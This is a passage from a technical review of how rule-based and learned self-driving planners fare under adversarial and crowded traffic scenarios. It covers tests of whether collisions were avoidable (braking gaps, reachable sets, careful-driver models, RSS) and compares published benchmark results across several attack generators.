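A sweep tests values that the researchers fixed in advance, and nothing in the scene works against the planner. Every planner gets the same number of runs, about 36 per family, so the sweep doesn't measure how many attempts an adversary would need. An adversary would also change several things at once. TFv6's reactions to clutter suggest that adding a few objects could move its boundary a long way, which a sweep of the corridor width alone can't show.

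A sweep shows where an attack would need little precision. Two cars parked 3 metres apart stopped the expert under every seed, and a vending machine half a metre into the lane made it crash every time. The traffic tests resemble an attack less, because the oncoming cars aren't trying to cause a collision. An adversary driving one of them could leave a usable gap, then speed up once the ego vehicle had started to turn.

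## When a failure counts against the planner

A crash shows a weakness in the planner only if some planner could have prevented it. For example, if an oncoming driver speeds up during the ego vehicle's left turn and hits it, the crash counts against the planner only if the ego vehicle could still have got out of the way.

A scenario is avoidable if some feasible response by the ego vehicle would prevent the failure. Feasibility depends on how hard the car can brake and steer, how quickly it reacts, and when it should have recognised the danger. Researchers make different assumptions about all of these, so the same crash can count against a planner in one study and not in another.

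### How much room braking needs

Suppose the ego vehicle is driving at 15 m/s when another car cuts in ahead at a steady 8 m/s. The closing speed Δ*v* is 7 m/s. The ego vehicle reacts after ρ = 0.5 seconds and then brakes at *b* = 6 m/s² until it has slowed to the other car's speed. To avoid a collision, it needs a gap of at least

$$d=\Delta v\,\rho+\frac{\Delta v^{2}}{2b}=3.5+4.1\approx 7.6\ \text{metres}$$

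If the gap is smaller, braking alone can't prevent the collision, though steering into a free lane might. Braking can still make the collision milder. If the car cuts in 5 metres ahead, braking lowers the closing speed at impact from 7 to about 5.6 m/s. A planner that doesn't brake at all in this case has a weakness, but a count of avoidable collisions would miss it because the collision was unavoidable.

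The required gap depends heavily on the assumed driver. *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems* (De Gelder and Op den Camp, 2024) describes two driver models based on a United Nations regulation for automated lane keeping. One reacts after 0.35 seconds and brakes at 6 m/s². The other reacts after 0.6 seconds and takes about another 0.6 seconds to build up to braking at 7.59 m/s². The table gives the gap needed in the example by each of these drivers and by an invented driver who reacts slowly and brakes gently.

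| Assumed driver | Reaction time | Braking | Gap needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick UN model | 0.35 s | 6 m/s² | 6.5 m |
| Driver in the example | 0.5 s | 6 m/s² | 7.6 m |
| Slower UN model | 0.6 s | builds up to 7.59 m/s² | 9.4 m |
| Slow, gentle driver | 1.0 s | 4 m/s² | 13.1 m |

If the car cuts in 8 metres ahead, the collision is avoidable under the quicker UN model but not under the slower one.

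The example also assumes that the other car appears in the lane instantly, but a real lane change gives some warning. When de Gelder and Op den Camp simplified recorded cut-ins in this way, their simulations generally produced many dangerous moments that the full recordings did not, because the ego vehicle had less time to react.

### Searching for a way out

One way to test whether a collision was avoidable is to search for a trajectory that escapes it, as STRIVE does after each crash. Finding one shows that the collision was avoidable within the assumed limits, but a search that finds none may have missed one.

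A more thorough test calculates the ego vehicle's reachable set, which contains every position and speed it could have at a given moment. The calculation starts from the vehicle's current state and finds every state it could reach in the next fraction of a second. It then removes the states in which the vehicle would hit something or leave the road, and repeats the process from the rest. If no states remain at some point, the vehicle could not have avoided crashing or leaving the road. In the example with a 5-metre gap and no room to steer, the set becomes empty about 0.74 seconds after the other car cuts in.

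According to *Generating Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios from Role-Typed Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, some generators use the same calculation to create attacks, by editing recorded traffic until the ego vehicle has little drivable space left. The calculation measures how dangerous a scene is independently of any particular planner. But like the search for an escape, it shows only that a way out exists, and a driver might not recognise it in time.

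### A careful driver as the yardstick

A third test compares the planner with a model of a careful driver. UN Regulation 157, which took effect in January 2021 according to the United Nations treaty record, prohibits automated lane-keeping systems from causing collisions that are reasonably foreseeable and preventable. A collision counts as preventable if a skilled and attentive human driver could have avoided it.

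The regulation is more specific about cut-ins. According to the text reproduced by Lexploria, a legal research site, the duty to avoid a collision applies if the other car keeps a steady, lower speed, its sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 seconds, and the time to collision is long enough when it enters the lane. The ego vehicle in the example needs at least 0.93 seconds, given a reaction time of 0.35 seconds and braking at 6 m/s².

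To apply the test to a crash, researchers replay the attacker's motion with the careful driver in place of the planner. If the careful driver avoids the collision, the crash counts against the planner. De Gelder and Op den Camp's results show how much this verdict depends on the choice of driver model. They varied the starting gap in scenes recorded on German motorways and ran four driver models through the same simulations.

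| Driver model | Collisions in 3,620 cut-ins | Collisions in 4,820 scenes where the vehicle ahead brakes |
|---|---|---|
| Quick UN model | 349 | 2,202 |
| Slower UN model | 538 | 1,303 |
| Responsibility-Sensitive Safety | 266 | 6 |
| Fuzzy safety model | 387 | 15 |

The two UN models react only when the time to collision becomes short, and they ignore the deceleration of the vehicle ahead, so they often brake too late. The other two models react earlier. If the quick UN model were the standard, a planner would be excused for crashing in 46 per cent of the braking scenes, compared with about 0.1 per cent under Responsibility-Sensitive Safety. Some of the cut-in collisions are of little use for judging any of these models, because the other car hit the ego vehicle from the side.

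*Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles* applied three such models to the crashes its attack method caused. The planner was at fault in 88.7 per cent of them under the fuzzy safety model, 79.7 per cent under a Japanese model of a careful driver, and 97.1 per cent under Responsibility-Sensitive Safety. It was at fault under all three models in 73.8 per cent of the crashes and under none of them in 2.2 per cent. The models gave differing results for the remaining 24 per cent.

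The same study found that only 7.3 per cent of STRIVE's collisions counted against the planner by the fuzzy model's standard, whereas STRIVE's own search had found a way to avoid 86.8 per cent. The two studies attacked different planners, which may explain part of the gap, but the tests also differ. STRIVE's search can steer and has access to the attacker's future path, while the fuzzy model stays on the ego vehicle's original path and can only brake, after a delay. A driver might therefore have avoided some of the other 92.7 per cent by steering, and even an attentive driver might not have avoided every collision that STRIVE's search could.

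A yes-or-no verdict also omits how close the case was. *A Quantitative Method to Determine What Collisions Are Reasonably Foreseeable and Preventable* (2023) instead uses simulations to estimate the probability that a skilled and attentive driver can't avoid the collision.

### Fault and responsibility

Benchmarks often use a simpler test based on who hit whom. In nuPlan, a collision is not the ego vehicle's fault if another car hits it from behind or while it is standing still, but it generally is if the ego vehicle's front hits something. This rule is quick to apply but doesn't test whether the collision was avoidable. In the worked example, if a car cuts in 3 metres ahead, the ego vehicle hits it before the half-second reaction time is over, yet the collision still counts as the ego vehicle's fault. Under the same rule, the ego vehicle is not at fault if it brakes hard for no reason and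 the car behind runs into it. A count of at-fault collisions would therefore miss crashes that an adversary causes by triggering unnecessary stops.

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) defines fault by how each driver behaved before the crash. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua developed it at Mobileye, a driver-assistance and self-driving technology company, and described it in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). RSS formalises five common-sense rules: don't hit anyone from behind, don't cut in recklessly, don't take the right of way unless it is given, be careful where visibility is limited, and avoid an accident if you can do so without causing another.

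The rule about hitting someone from behind requires a minimum distance of

$$d_{\min}=\left[v_r\rho+\tfrac12 a\rho^{2}+\frac{(v_r+a\rho)^{2}}{2b_{\min}}-\frac{v_f^{2}}{2b_{\max}}\right]_+$$

where *v*ᵣ and *v*_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and the subscript + means that a negative result counts as zero. The formula covers a worst case in which the front car brakes at up to *b*_max while the rear car accelerates at up to *a* during its response time ρ, then brakes at no less than *b*_min. When the distance becomes unsafe, the rear car must respond in time and keep braking at *b*_min or harder until the distance is safe again or it has stopped. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a car which always does this never hits the car ahead, as long as that car neither brakes harder than *b*_max nor drives backwards.

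In the worked example, with a maximum acceleration of 2 m/s² and maximum braking by the front car of 8 m/s², RSS requires a gap of 25.1 metres, more than three times the 7.6 metres needed if the front car keeps its speed. If the other car cuts in 5 metres ahead, the ego vehicle must brake as the rules require, but if it does so and still crashes, it isn't responsible under RSS. This definition of responsibility doesn't depend on how a planner works, so it applies to both rule-based and learned planners.

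Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge that the constants involve a trade-off. A higher *b*_max covers more emergencies but makes the ego vehicle more defensive. If *b*_max were infinite, the ego vehicle would have to treat every car ahead as stationary, which in the example means keeping 29.1 metres away. They argue that regulators should set the constants.

All of these tests are hand-written rules with thresholds, so moving the attacker by a centimetre can change an unavoidable crash into an avoidable one. A test can also favour planners built on the same assumptions. A planner programmed to follow RSS would never be responsible for a rear-end collision by the RSS standard, as long as its measurements and brakes worked. A learned planner might drive just as safely and still break the RSS rules occasionally. Comparing the two fairly requires more than one standard, or a graded measure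 such as the deceleration needed to avoid the crash.

### Attacks that break the rules

Testing a planner's response to an attack is of little use if the attack was impossible or absurd. *KG-ASG* (Wang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "false attack success" for crashes that an attacker causes by leaving the road, breaking lane rules or accelerating abnormally, and for crashes that involve several vehicles at once. Its generator assigns one vehicle to cause the collision and up to two others to hem in the ego vehicle, then checks the trajectories against traffic rules and physical limits. The researchers measured the effect of these checks with an ego vehicle that followed a fixed path.

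| Checks | Attack succeeds | Excessive acceleration | Leaves the road | Signal violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.2% | 58.8% | 7.4% | 3.6% |
| Traffic rules | 92.6% | 89.8% | 0.8% | 0.0% |
| Physical limits | 84.4% | 13.0% | 0.2% | 0.9% |
| Both | 92.4% | 13.0% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

With only the traffic rules, the attackers drove legally but accelerated even more violently than before. Attacks succeeded more often with both traffic rules and physical limits than with physical limits alone. Discarding bad attacks wouldn't by itself raise the success rate, so the checks probably also influence which attacks the generator chooses.

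A stricter success rate counts only cases in which the designated attacker, and no other vehicle, caused the collision without any road or signal violation. Two versions of the generator had almost the same raw success rate, 92.8 and 92.6 per cent, but their stricter rates were 68.8 and 92.2 per cent.

However, an attack can pass all these checks and still be unavoidable, because none of them tests whether the ego vehicle can escape. The supporting vehicles are there to reduce its room to do so. An ego vehicle on a fixed path can't respond, so these success rates describe the attacks rather than any planner's weaknesses. Against a learned planner that could react, the attacks succeeded in 39 per cent of cases.

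### Fixing the attack before the response

*Generating Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios from Role-Typed Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* builds avoidability into the attack itself. Signal temporal logic is a notation for stating what measured quantities must do over time. For example, the requirement that the vehicle ahead brakes hard is

$$\mathbf F_{[0.8,\,2]}\;\mathbf G_{[0,\,1]}\;\big(\text{acceleration}<-3.5\ \text{m/s}^2\big)$$

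**G** means "throughout" and **F** means "at some point", so the vehicle must brake harder than 3.5 m/s² for a full second, starting between 0.8 and 2 seconds into the scene. The method then works as follows:

1. It starts with a 5-second scene in which the ego vehicle doesn't crash.
2. It changes the attacker's motion as little as possible until the attack would endanger an ego vehicle that didn't react.
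3. It finds the moment when the attack becomes observable. For braking, this is when the attacker starts to slow by more than 2 m/s² for at least 0.4 seconds.
4. It fixes the attacker's motion and keeps the ego vehicle on its original course for another 0.6 seconds, to allow for reaction time.
5. It looks for the smallest change to the rest of the ego vehicle's drive that avoids a collision and stays on the road.

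The order matters because the attack and the response can otherwise distort each other. When the researchers let the ego vehicle's safety requirements move the attacker too, the share of valid scenarios fell from 71 to 1 per cent, since the easiest way to make the ego vehicle safe was to move the attacker away. When they kept the requirements separate but computed the attack and the response at the same time, the attacker chased the ego vehicle as it responded. In 41 per cent of cut-ins, the attacker would have hit the ego vehicle if the ego vehicle had stayed on its original course, although the specification required only an unsafe gap.

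A scenario counts as avoidable if the ego vehicle can stay on its original course until the reaction time is over and then avoid every collision without leaving the road. Being struck from behind doesn't count as a collision, and 14 of the 284 valid scenarios in the main comparison of generation methods qualified only because of this exception. The search for a response uses the attacker's future motion, so the researchers also tested a response that doesn't use it, which was to brake in the lane once the reaction time was over. This avoided a collision in all 284 scenarios and never required braking at more than 2.0 m/s², a third of the braking in the worked example.

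The researchers then ran two learned planners, Diffusion Planner and Flow Planner, in closed loop on 100 avoidable scenarios from nuScenes and 100 from CommonRoad, another collection of traffic scenes. A planner failed if it had an at-fault collision or left the drivable area. The table gives failure rates with 95 per cent intervals.

| Scenes | Planner | Original | Attacked | Increase in points |
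|---|---|---|---|---|
| nuScenes | Diffusion Planner | 0% (0–1) | 6% (2–10) | 5 (2–10) |
| nuScenes | Flow Planner | 2% (0–5) | 17% (11–24) | 15 (9–21) |
| CommonRoad | Diffusion Planner | 3% (0–7) | 13% (8–20) | 10 (3–18) |
| CommonRoad | Flow Planner | 4% (1–8) | 18% (8–28) | 15 (5–25) |

The added failures show real weaknesses in the planner, since a safe course existed in each scenario. However, the original CommonRoad scenes are easier than typical ones, because the ego vehicle's original course came from Diffusion Planner itself and the researchers kept only scenes in which that course was safe.

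In a harsher version of the attacks, the attacker brakes to a standstill, and an ego vehicle that hasn't yet reacted must brake at more than 4 m/s² to stop safely behind it. Results for this version cover only the cut-in and braking scenes where it was valid, so they aren't comparable with the rates for the 100 scenarios. The next table compares standard and harsher attacks on the same scenes.

| Scenes | Planner | Standard attack | Harsher attack | Increase in points |
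|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 nuScenes, braking | Diffusion Planner | 8% | 11% | 3 (0–6) |
| 64 nuScenes, braking | Flow Planner | 13% | 42% | 29 (18–38) |
| 82 CommonRoad, braking | Diffusion Planner | 9% | 28% | 20 (11–29) |
| 82 CommonRoad, braking | Flow Planner | 14% | 57% | 43 (32–52) |
| 62 nuScenes, cut-in | Diffusion Planner | 2% | 15% | 12 (6–20) |
| 62 nuScenes, cut-in | Flow Planner | 9% | 58% | 49 (38–65) |

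Changing one constant in the specification raised Flow Planner's failure rate by 29 to 49 points. A failure rate means little unless the study also reports how hard the attacks were to avoid. In the 64 nuScenes braking scenes, half the harsher attacks could be avoided by braking at 2.0 m/s² or less, and the hardest required 4.0 m/s².

### Weighing stops against collisions

By the failure measure in that study, a planner that stopped at the start of every scene and never moved again would score almost perfectly. It would never leave the road, and under the rules almost no collision with a stationary car would count against it. Any measure that counts only collisions also favours a planner that stays stopped.

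Even mild caution can reduce both a planner's failures and its progress. After the researchers retrained Diffusion Planner on their scenarios, it failed in 34.0 per cent of a separate set of critical scenes. The rate fell to 26.7 per cent when they changed the training examples so that the ego vehicle kept a gap of at least 1.5 seconds after an attack began. In the unattacked versions of those scenes, the more cautious planner travelled less far, by 2.6 per cent of the human driver's distance. That may be a good trade, but a count of collisions alone would not include the lost distance.

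Regulators already treat needless braking as a fault. The UN rules for emergency braking systems, as amended by UNECE (2021), require these systems to avoid emergency braking when there is no risk of an imminent collision. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues likewise reject overly defensive driving because it confuses other drivers and blocks traffic. Their example of excessive caution is a car that changes lanes only if nobody else would have to adjust.

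Comparing planners on both kinds of failure requires judging how much worse a collision is than an unnecessary stop. Suppose that in 100 attacked scenes, planner A has 2 avoidable collisions and 30 unnecessary stops, while planner B has 5 collisions and 3 unnecessary stops. A has 3 fewer collisions but 27 more stops, so it is better only if a collision is more than nine times as bad as a stop. Most people would accept far more than nine short delays to prevent a serious crash. But if the collisions are scrapes at walking pace and the stops happen on a motorway exit ramp, B may be the safer planner. Decision accuracy, the measure used in the tests with parked cars, gives passable and blocked scenes equal weight however serious the mistakes are, so it doesn't show which planner is better.

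Unnecessary stops also need a test like the one avoidability provides for collisions. PlanFuzz's invariants provide one for objects such as boxes outside the lane. The judgement is harder when an attacker brakes in front of the ego vehicle, because the planner should slow down and only the excess delay is a fault. Comparing the planner with a careful reference driver could help here too. If that driver loses 3 seconds in the scene and the planner is still waiting after a minute, the planner is responsible for the other 57 seconds.

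## Rule-based and learned planners under the same attack

Few studies run the same attack against both kinds of planner. Most of those count collisions without testing whether a careful driver could have avoided them, and hardly any count unnecessary stops. The learned planners usually collided more often than the rule-based ones. The size of the difference depends on which planners the researchers picked, how the attack worked and which collisions they counted.

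### Three cars against one lane change

*Adversarial Evaluation of Autonomous Vehicles in Lane-Change Scenarios* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2020) tests two planners in CARLA on a single manoeuvre, in which the ego vehicle has 30 seconds and 300 metres to move one lane to the left. One car drives ahead of it in its own lane, and two more drive in the target lane, one at each end of the gap. The attack controls the throttle and brakes of all three cars together but can't steer them.

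The rule-based planner changes lanes when the gaps to these cars are large enough. The learned planner is, strictly speaking, a combined planner, because a network trained by reinforcement learning decides when to start a lane change and conventional software computes and follows the trajectory. In ordinary traffic, both planners completed more than 99 per cent of their lane changes.

The researchers then trained 100 attackers against each planner, also by reinforcement learning. Each attacker started from a different random network and stopped training once it no longer improved or had reached a set reward, so that the attackers would learn different tactics. Against the gap rule, most of them learned to block the way with the two cars in front while the car behind closed the gap. The rule avoided a crash in most runs but completed only 7.1 per cent of its lane changes. The learned planner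 crashed in 90.6 per cent of runs. It sometimes drove into one of the cars in front and sometimes stopped although it had room to change lanes.

How aggressive the attackers became depended on their reward:

$$r_{\text{attacker}}=-\,r_{\text{ego}}+\beta\,r_{\text{rule}}$$

The ego vehicle's reward is 100 for a finished lane change, −50 for a collision, and otherwise a tenth of its speed at each step. An attacking car is penalised 50 times β when it breaks a traffic rule. With β = 1, the value used for the main results, an attacker that breaks one rule to cause a collision gains 50 and loses 50. With β = 0.1 it loses only 5, for a net gain of 45. In that setting the car behind learned to accelerate suddenly into the ego vehicle, although it would be to blame for the crash. Crash rates fell as β rose, so the figure of 90.6 per cent depends on how β balances hostility against obeying the rules.

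The learned planner's crashes count against it because it could probably have avoided most of them by staying in its lane. It had trained on only about 500 drives, all in ordinary traffic, and Chen and colleagues attribute its crashes to scenes that were absent from its training. The gap rule's low success rate is harder to interpret because three cooperating cars can keep the gap shorter than the ego vehicle, in which case no planner could change lanes safely. The study doesn't report how often the rule rejected a gap that was large enough, so it doesn't show that the rule was too cautious.

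### CrashDojo's five planners

Jing and colleagues ran their CrashDojo attacks against two learned and three rule-based planners. Each planner ran once per scene on 100 nuPlan and 100 nuScenes scenes. The attacker adapts its path to the ego vehicle during the run. The table shows the number of scenes in which the ego vehicle touched the attacker and the number in which it touched any vehicle.

| Planner | Kind | nuPlan, attacker | nuPlan, any vehicle | nuScenes, attacker | nuScenes, any vehicle |
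|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion Planner | learned | 21 | 55 | 13 | 27 |
| Flow Planner | learned | 48 | 60 | 28 | 38 |
| IDM | rule-based | 24 | 66 | 17 | 32 |
| STRIVE's planner | rule-based | 4 | 59 | 3 | 21 |
| PDM-Closed | rule-based | 1 | 52 | 2 | 14 |

Rule-based planners did much better by the first count. Across both datasets, they touched the attacker in 8.5 per cent of runs, compared with 27.5 per cent for the learned planners. By the second count the gap was much smaller, at 40.7 per cent for the rule-based planners and 45.0 per cent for the learned ones.

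Most of the rule-based planners' collisions were with traffic other than the attacker. PDM-Closed collided with the attacker in 3 of 200 scenes, but with some other vehicle in at least 63 others. Those vehicles replay their recorded movements and don't brake for the ego vehicle, so a planner that drives more slowly than the recorded driver can get hit from behind. The counts include such collisions because they ignore fault. A slow planner may also escape the attacker because it isn't where the attack was designed to hit it. The published metrics don't include the ego vehicle's progress, which would help distinguish good driving from lagging behind.

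Results also varied widely within each group, which the averages don't show. Diffusion Planner touched the attacker in 34 of the 200 scenes, compared with 41 for IDM and 76 for Flow Planner. Comparing only IDM with Diffusion Planner would have shown no advantage for rule-based planners, while comparing only PDM-Closed with Flow Planner would have shown a very large one.

Jing and colleagues also tested variations of the attack on 100 other nuScenes scenes, running each version three times against IDM and Diffusion Planner. The percentages are rates of contact with the designated attacker.

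| Attack | IDM | Diffusion Planner |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary generated traffic, no hostility | 4.3% | 9.0% |
| Random attacker | 12.3% | 7.7% |
| Attacker with the shortest time to collision | 13.3% | 11.0% |
| CrashDojo's attacker, general push towards contact | 14.0% | 17.3% |
| Full CrashDojo | 14.7% | 23.0% |

Diffusion Planner looks weaker than IDM under the full attack and stronger when the attacker is random, though three runs of the same 100 scenes are too few to be sure of the difference with random attackers. Carefully choosing the attacker and its manoeuvre tripled Diffusion Planner's contacts but barely changed IDM's. This may be because almost any nearby car can cause trouble for IDM, while Diffusion Planner has more specific weaknesses that a well-chosen attack exploits. Under the full attack, IDM had fewer contacts than Diffusion Planner, but they were harder, with an average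 relative speed of 8.3 m/s compared with 5.3 m/s.

The study also ran two older generators on the main 200 scenes. SAFE-SIM, which like CrashDojo adapts to the ego vehicle during the run, produced a similar pattern. Under one version of CCDiff, which steers several cars at once, IDM touched a designated attacker in 22 scenes, compared with 16 for Diffusion Planner and 18 for Flow Planner. The learned planners' disadvantage in this study therefore depends partly on the kind of attack.

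### Crowded traffic without an attacker

Planners can also fail in difficult traffic that is not adversarial. Hagedorn, Donkov and colleagues (2025), in *When Planners Meet Reality*, replaced nuPlan's usual IDM traffic with SMART, a model trained on recordings of how vehicles move. IDM cars respond only to the vehicle ahead in their lane. SMART cars also react to neighbours in other lanes and can change lanes. The researchers tested 13 planners and a replay of the human driver.

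Nearly all planners scored lower in SMART traffic. On 1,090 typical scenes, the imitation planners lost 5.2 points on average and the rule-based planners lost 2.0. On 280 hard scenes, the rule-based planners lost more, 4.5 points compared with 2.8 for the imitation planners. But the rule-based averages cover only two planners. IDM lost nothing on the typical scenes and 7 points on the hard ones, while PDM-Closed lost 4 and 2.

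The hard scenes also put PDM-Closed at a disadvantage, because they were chosen as the ones in which it scored lowest. *RAD-LAD* (2026) notes that such benchmarks partly reflect the limits of PDM-Closed's design, which doesn't reconsider its choice of lanes. Even so, PDM-Closed scored 74 on the hard scenes in SMART traffic, second only to CaRL, the planner trained by reinforcement learning, which scored 82. No planner trained purely by imitation scored above 63.

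Hagedorn and colleagues then used 30 lane-change scenes from interPlan, a set of nuPlan scenes that other researchers had made harder by hand. Ten scenes have light traffic, ten medium and ten dense. These are the scores in SMART traffic for the two rule-based planners and the seven learned ones:

| Planner | Kind | Light | Medium | Dense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDM | rule-based | 59 | 58 | 53 |
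| PDM-Closed | rule-based | 62 | 54 | 46 |
| Urban Driver | imitation | 0 | 15 | 0 |
| GC-PGP | imitation | 35 | 10 | 0 |
| PlanCNN | imitation | 56 | 12 | 0 |
| PDM-Open | imitation | 33 | 14 | 0 |
| PlanTF | imitation | 34 | 37 | 42 |
| Diffusion Planner | imitation | 21 | 40 | 27 |
| CaRL | reinforcement | 69 | 49 | 29 |

The two rule-based planners tested degraded smoothly at their limits, as the researchers conclude, but their claim that all learned planners degrade abruptly is too strong. PlanCNN did, with its score falling from 56 to 12 to 0. But CaRL's decline was steep but steady, at 20 points per step, and PlanTF improved as traffic got denser. With ten scenes per level, a single scene can move a score by up to 10 points.

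nuPlan also penalises hesitation much less than collisions, so a car that stays in its lane can keep much of its score even if it misses its route. This helps the rule-based planners, which, according to Hagedorn and colleagues, failed more gracefully, for example by not changing lanes. IDM only controls the car's speed behind the vehicle ahead, yet it outscored six of the seven learned planners in light traffic. Staying in lane is probably the right decision in dense traffic, where a safe gap may not exist, but in light traffic it is a failure, and an adversary who wanted the car to miss its turn would have succeeded.

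Each car in SMART traffic makes the movement to which the model assigns the highest probability, not one chosen to cause a failure, so the traffic isn't an attack. The study therefore supports the claim that many imitation planners handle unfamiliar traffic badly, but it can't show how easily an adversary could find their weak points.

### Textbook planners on UniAD's perception

nuPlan's perfect perception may favour rules that depend on exact measurements. Look avoided this problem by giving UniAD's learned planner and sixteen textbook planners the same imperfect perception. The comparison ran in HUGSIM, a simulator that renders camera images from reconstructions of real drives and inserts extra cars. Its score multiplies the share of the route completed by an average safety and comfort score, so a planner that stops for everything does badly.

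Over 436 scenarios, UniAD's planner scored 32.0 and the best textbook planner scored 41.8. The textbook planner uses hybrid A\* to search for a path the car can drive, then optimises the motion along it. Its advantage depended on what the inserted car did. The gains below are given with one standard error.

| Inserted car | UniAD's planner | Best textbook planner | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stands still | 26.6 | 45.4 | 18.8 ± 4.2 |
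| Comes towards the ego vehicle | 12.5 | 30.3 | 17.8 ± 4.1 |
| Crosses | 22.0 | 37.1 | 15.1 ± 8.0 |
| Drives in the same direction | 44.0 | 54.9 | 10.8 ± 3.4 |
| Several types | 21.1 | 30.9 | 9.8 ± 5.4 |
| None | 59.3 | 67.4 | 8.1 ± 3.0 |
| Steers at the ego vehicle | 13.9 | 12.9 | −1.0 ± 2.8 |

The textbook planner was already about 8 points ahead in scenes with no inserted car, so difficult traffic doesn't explain all of its lead. The lead disappears against cars that steer at the ego vehicle, which are the closest to an attack. Both planners scored so low against these cars that neither had much of a defence. In the scenes where the textbook planner lost by the most, UniAD's faster planner had already passed when the other car arrived, while the slower textbook planner was still in the way.

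The textbook planner's caution explains only part of the overall gain. After one second it was driving at 2.2 m/s on average, compared with 3.5 m/s for UniAD's planner. But the gain was 14.6 points in the 110 scenarios where the two drove at nearly the same speed over the first 4 seconds, and only 4.0 points in the 133 where the textbook planner was much slower. The simulator probably contributes more, because HUGSIM doesn't penalise driving in the oncoming lane, which makes it easier to go around a stationary car.

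Both planners used the same perception, so comparing them also helps locate the fault. UniAD's planner hit a car in 182 runs. In 31 of these, the textbook planner completed the route, so the fault lay in UniAD's planner. In another 131, both planners hit a car, and Look can't determine whether perception or planning failed.

### How much rule-based planners differ

The other fifteen textbook planners make the advantage of rule-based planning look weaker. Nine of the sixteen scored above UniAD's planner and seven below, with scores ranging from 26.2 to 41.8. Keeping the hybrid A\* path but changing the method of choosing the speed lowered the score from 41.8 to as little as 30.7, a slightly larger difference than the one between UniAD's planner and the best textbook planner.

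All sixteen planners collided less often per step than UniAD's learned planner, but only the best two also completed more of the route. The other fourteen drove more slowly and did not get as far, so counting only collisions would have made them look better than the learned planner.

In *Controllable Collision Scenario Generation via Collision Pattern Prediction*, Chen, Kung and colleagues (2025) attacked three rule-based planners with the same set of generated collision scenarios. A tester chooses a type of collision and the time until it happens. A network then predicts where the two cars would be at impact, and a formula gives the attacking car a smooth path to that point. The attacking car follows this path whatever the planner does. The table shows how often each planner collided.

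| Type of collision | IDM | STRIVE's planner | PDM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lane change | 16% | 31% | 19% |
| Opposite direction | 30% | 52% | 37% |
| Rear end | 65% | 18% | 76% |
| Crossing at a junction | 20% | 28% | 18% |
| Left turn across the other car's path | 6% | 22% | 39% |
| Average | 29% | 30% | 39% |

Each planner has different weaknesses. The researchers attribute IDM's lower rates to the way it treats the attacker as the vehicle ahead and brakes early. STRIVE's planner makes only small changes to the recorded speed, so it stays close to the course that the attack was built to hit. PDM, which the researchers take from the 2023 nuPlan challenge, assumes that every other car will keep its current velocity, and they attribute its high average to this assumption.

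The average also depends heavily on the mix of attacks. Without the rear-end cases, STRIVE's planner is the worst of the three instead of PDM, colliding in about 33 per cent of scenes, compared with about 28 for PDM and 18 for IDM. The rear-end cases are questionable evidence because in some of them the attacker comes from behind, where a car that brakes early is easier to hit, and the rates include collisions regardless of fault.

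PDM therefore had the most collisions of the three planners in the collision-pattern study, while PDM-Closed had the fewest contacts with the attacker of the five planners in CrashDojo. The assumption of constant velocity can't be the whole explanation, because most CrashDojo attacks also involved a car changing its speed. The collision-pattern study tested no learned planner, but its results show that knowing a planner is rule-based is little help in predicting how it will behave under a given attack.

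### Which way the comparisons point

The table covers the studies that ran both kinds of planner, along with two that the earlier discussion of attacks through traffic introduced.

| Study | Attack or traffic | Result for collisions or score | Stops and lost progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, lane change | 100 trained attackers per planner | learned planner crashed far more | rule mostly got stuck, perhaps unavoidably |
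| Jing and colleagues, contact with the attacker | adaptive attack, 200 scenes | learned planners worse as a group, but Diffusion Planner no worse than IDM | not counted |
| Jing and colleagues, contact with any vehicle | same runs | small difference | not counted |
| Hagedorn and colleagues, dense lane changes | crowded traffic, no attacker | rule-based planners kept more of their score | counted, but cheap |
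| Hagedorn and colleagues, hard scenes | ordinary traffic, no attacker | CaRL best, PDM-Closed second, imitation planners behind | counted, but cheap |
| Look, most inserted cars | fixed behaviour, no search | best textbook planner ahead of UniAD's | counted |
| Look, cars steering at the ego vehicle | fixed behaviour, no search | no difference | counted |
| *World Models as Adversaries* | learned attack by one or two cars | both kinds lost a little | counted in the score |
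| *Generating Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios from Role-Typed Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* | avoidable attacks | increases in failures overlap | not counted |

In the last row, the deterministic reference planner's increase is 7 points, with an interval of 2 to 12. The learned planners' increases of 5 to 15 points overlap so much with this interval that the study could not have distinguished the planners even if they had all run in the same simulation framework.

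### What else could explain the differences

Whether the ego vehicle reacts can change the result more than the choice of attack does. *Steerable Adversarial Scenario Generation through Test-Time Preference Alignment* (Nie, Mei and colleagues, 2025) applied several attack methods to recorded Waymo scenes, first with the ego vehicle replaying its recorded path and then with it driven by a policy trained by reinforcement learning. The table shows how often four of the attacks succeeded. SAGE is the paper's own method, and it lets a tester adjust how hostile the attack is.

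| Attack | Against a replayed path | Against the learned policy |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-written attack | 100% | 65.6% |
| CAT | 94.9% | 30.3% |
| SAGE, fully hostile | 76.2% | 28.4% |
| SAGE, no weight on hostility | 16.3% | 11.2% |

Full hostility added 60 points to SAGE's success rate against the replayed path but only 17 against the policy, so a high success rate against a replay is weak evidence about any planner. Wang and colleagues, who built the attack generator KG-ASG, also warn against comparing open-loop and closed-loop success rates directly.

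Another problem is that none of the comparisons reports how many attempts an adversary needed before the first failure, although exploitability depends on that number. Chen and colleagues trained the same number of attackers against both lane-change planners, but each attacker could stop training at a different point, and the paper doesn't state how many drives the training took. CrashDojo's main test used one run per scene. KG-ASG tries again after a planner avoids failure, and its paper compares each planner only with that planner's own earlier result. Without a shared limit on retries, a planner that faced more of them would look more exploitable than it is.

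Perfect perception probably helps rule-based planners, since a minimum-gap rule depends on measuring the gap accurately. The lane-change planners, CrashDojo's planners and everything tested on nuPlan received exact positions. Look's results suggest that this accuracy matters. Of the sixteen textbook planners, the best on nuPlan's typical scenes was a simple method that follows the route and samples small deviations from it, with a score of 90.0. With UniAD's perception and no detailed map, the same method scored less than 3 points above UniAD's planner. Hybrid A\* with optimisation was clearly the best on UniAD's perception but scored only 81.6 on nuPlan. The two benchmarks also differ in their scenes and scoring, so perception may not account for the whole change.

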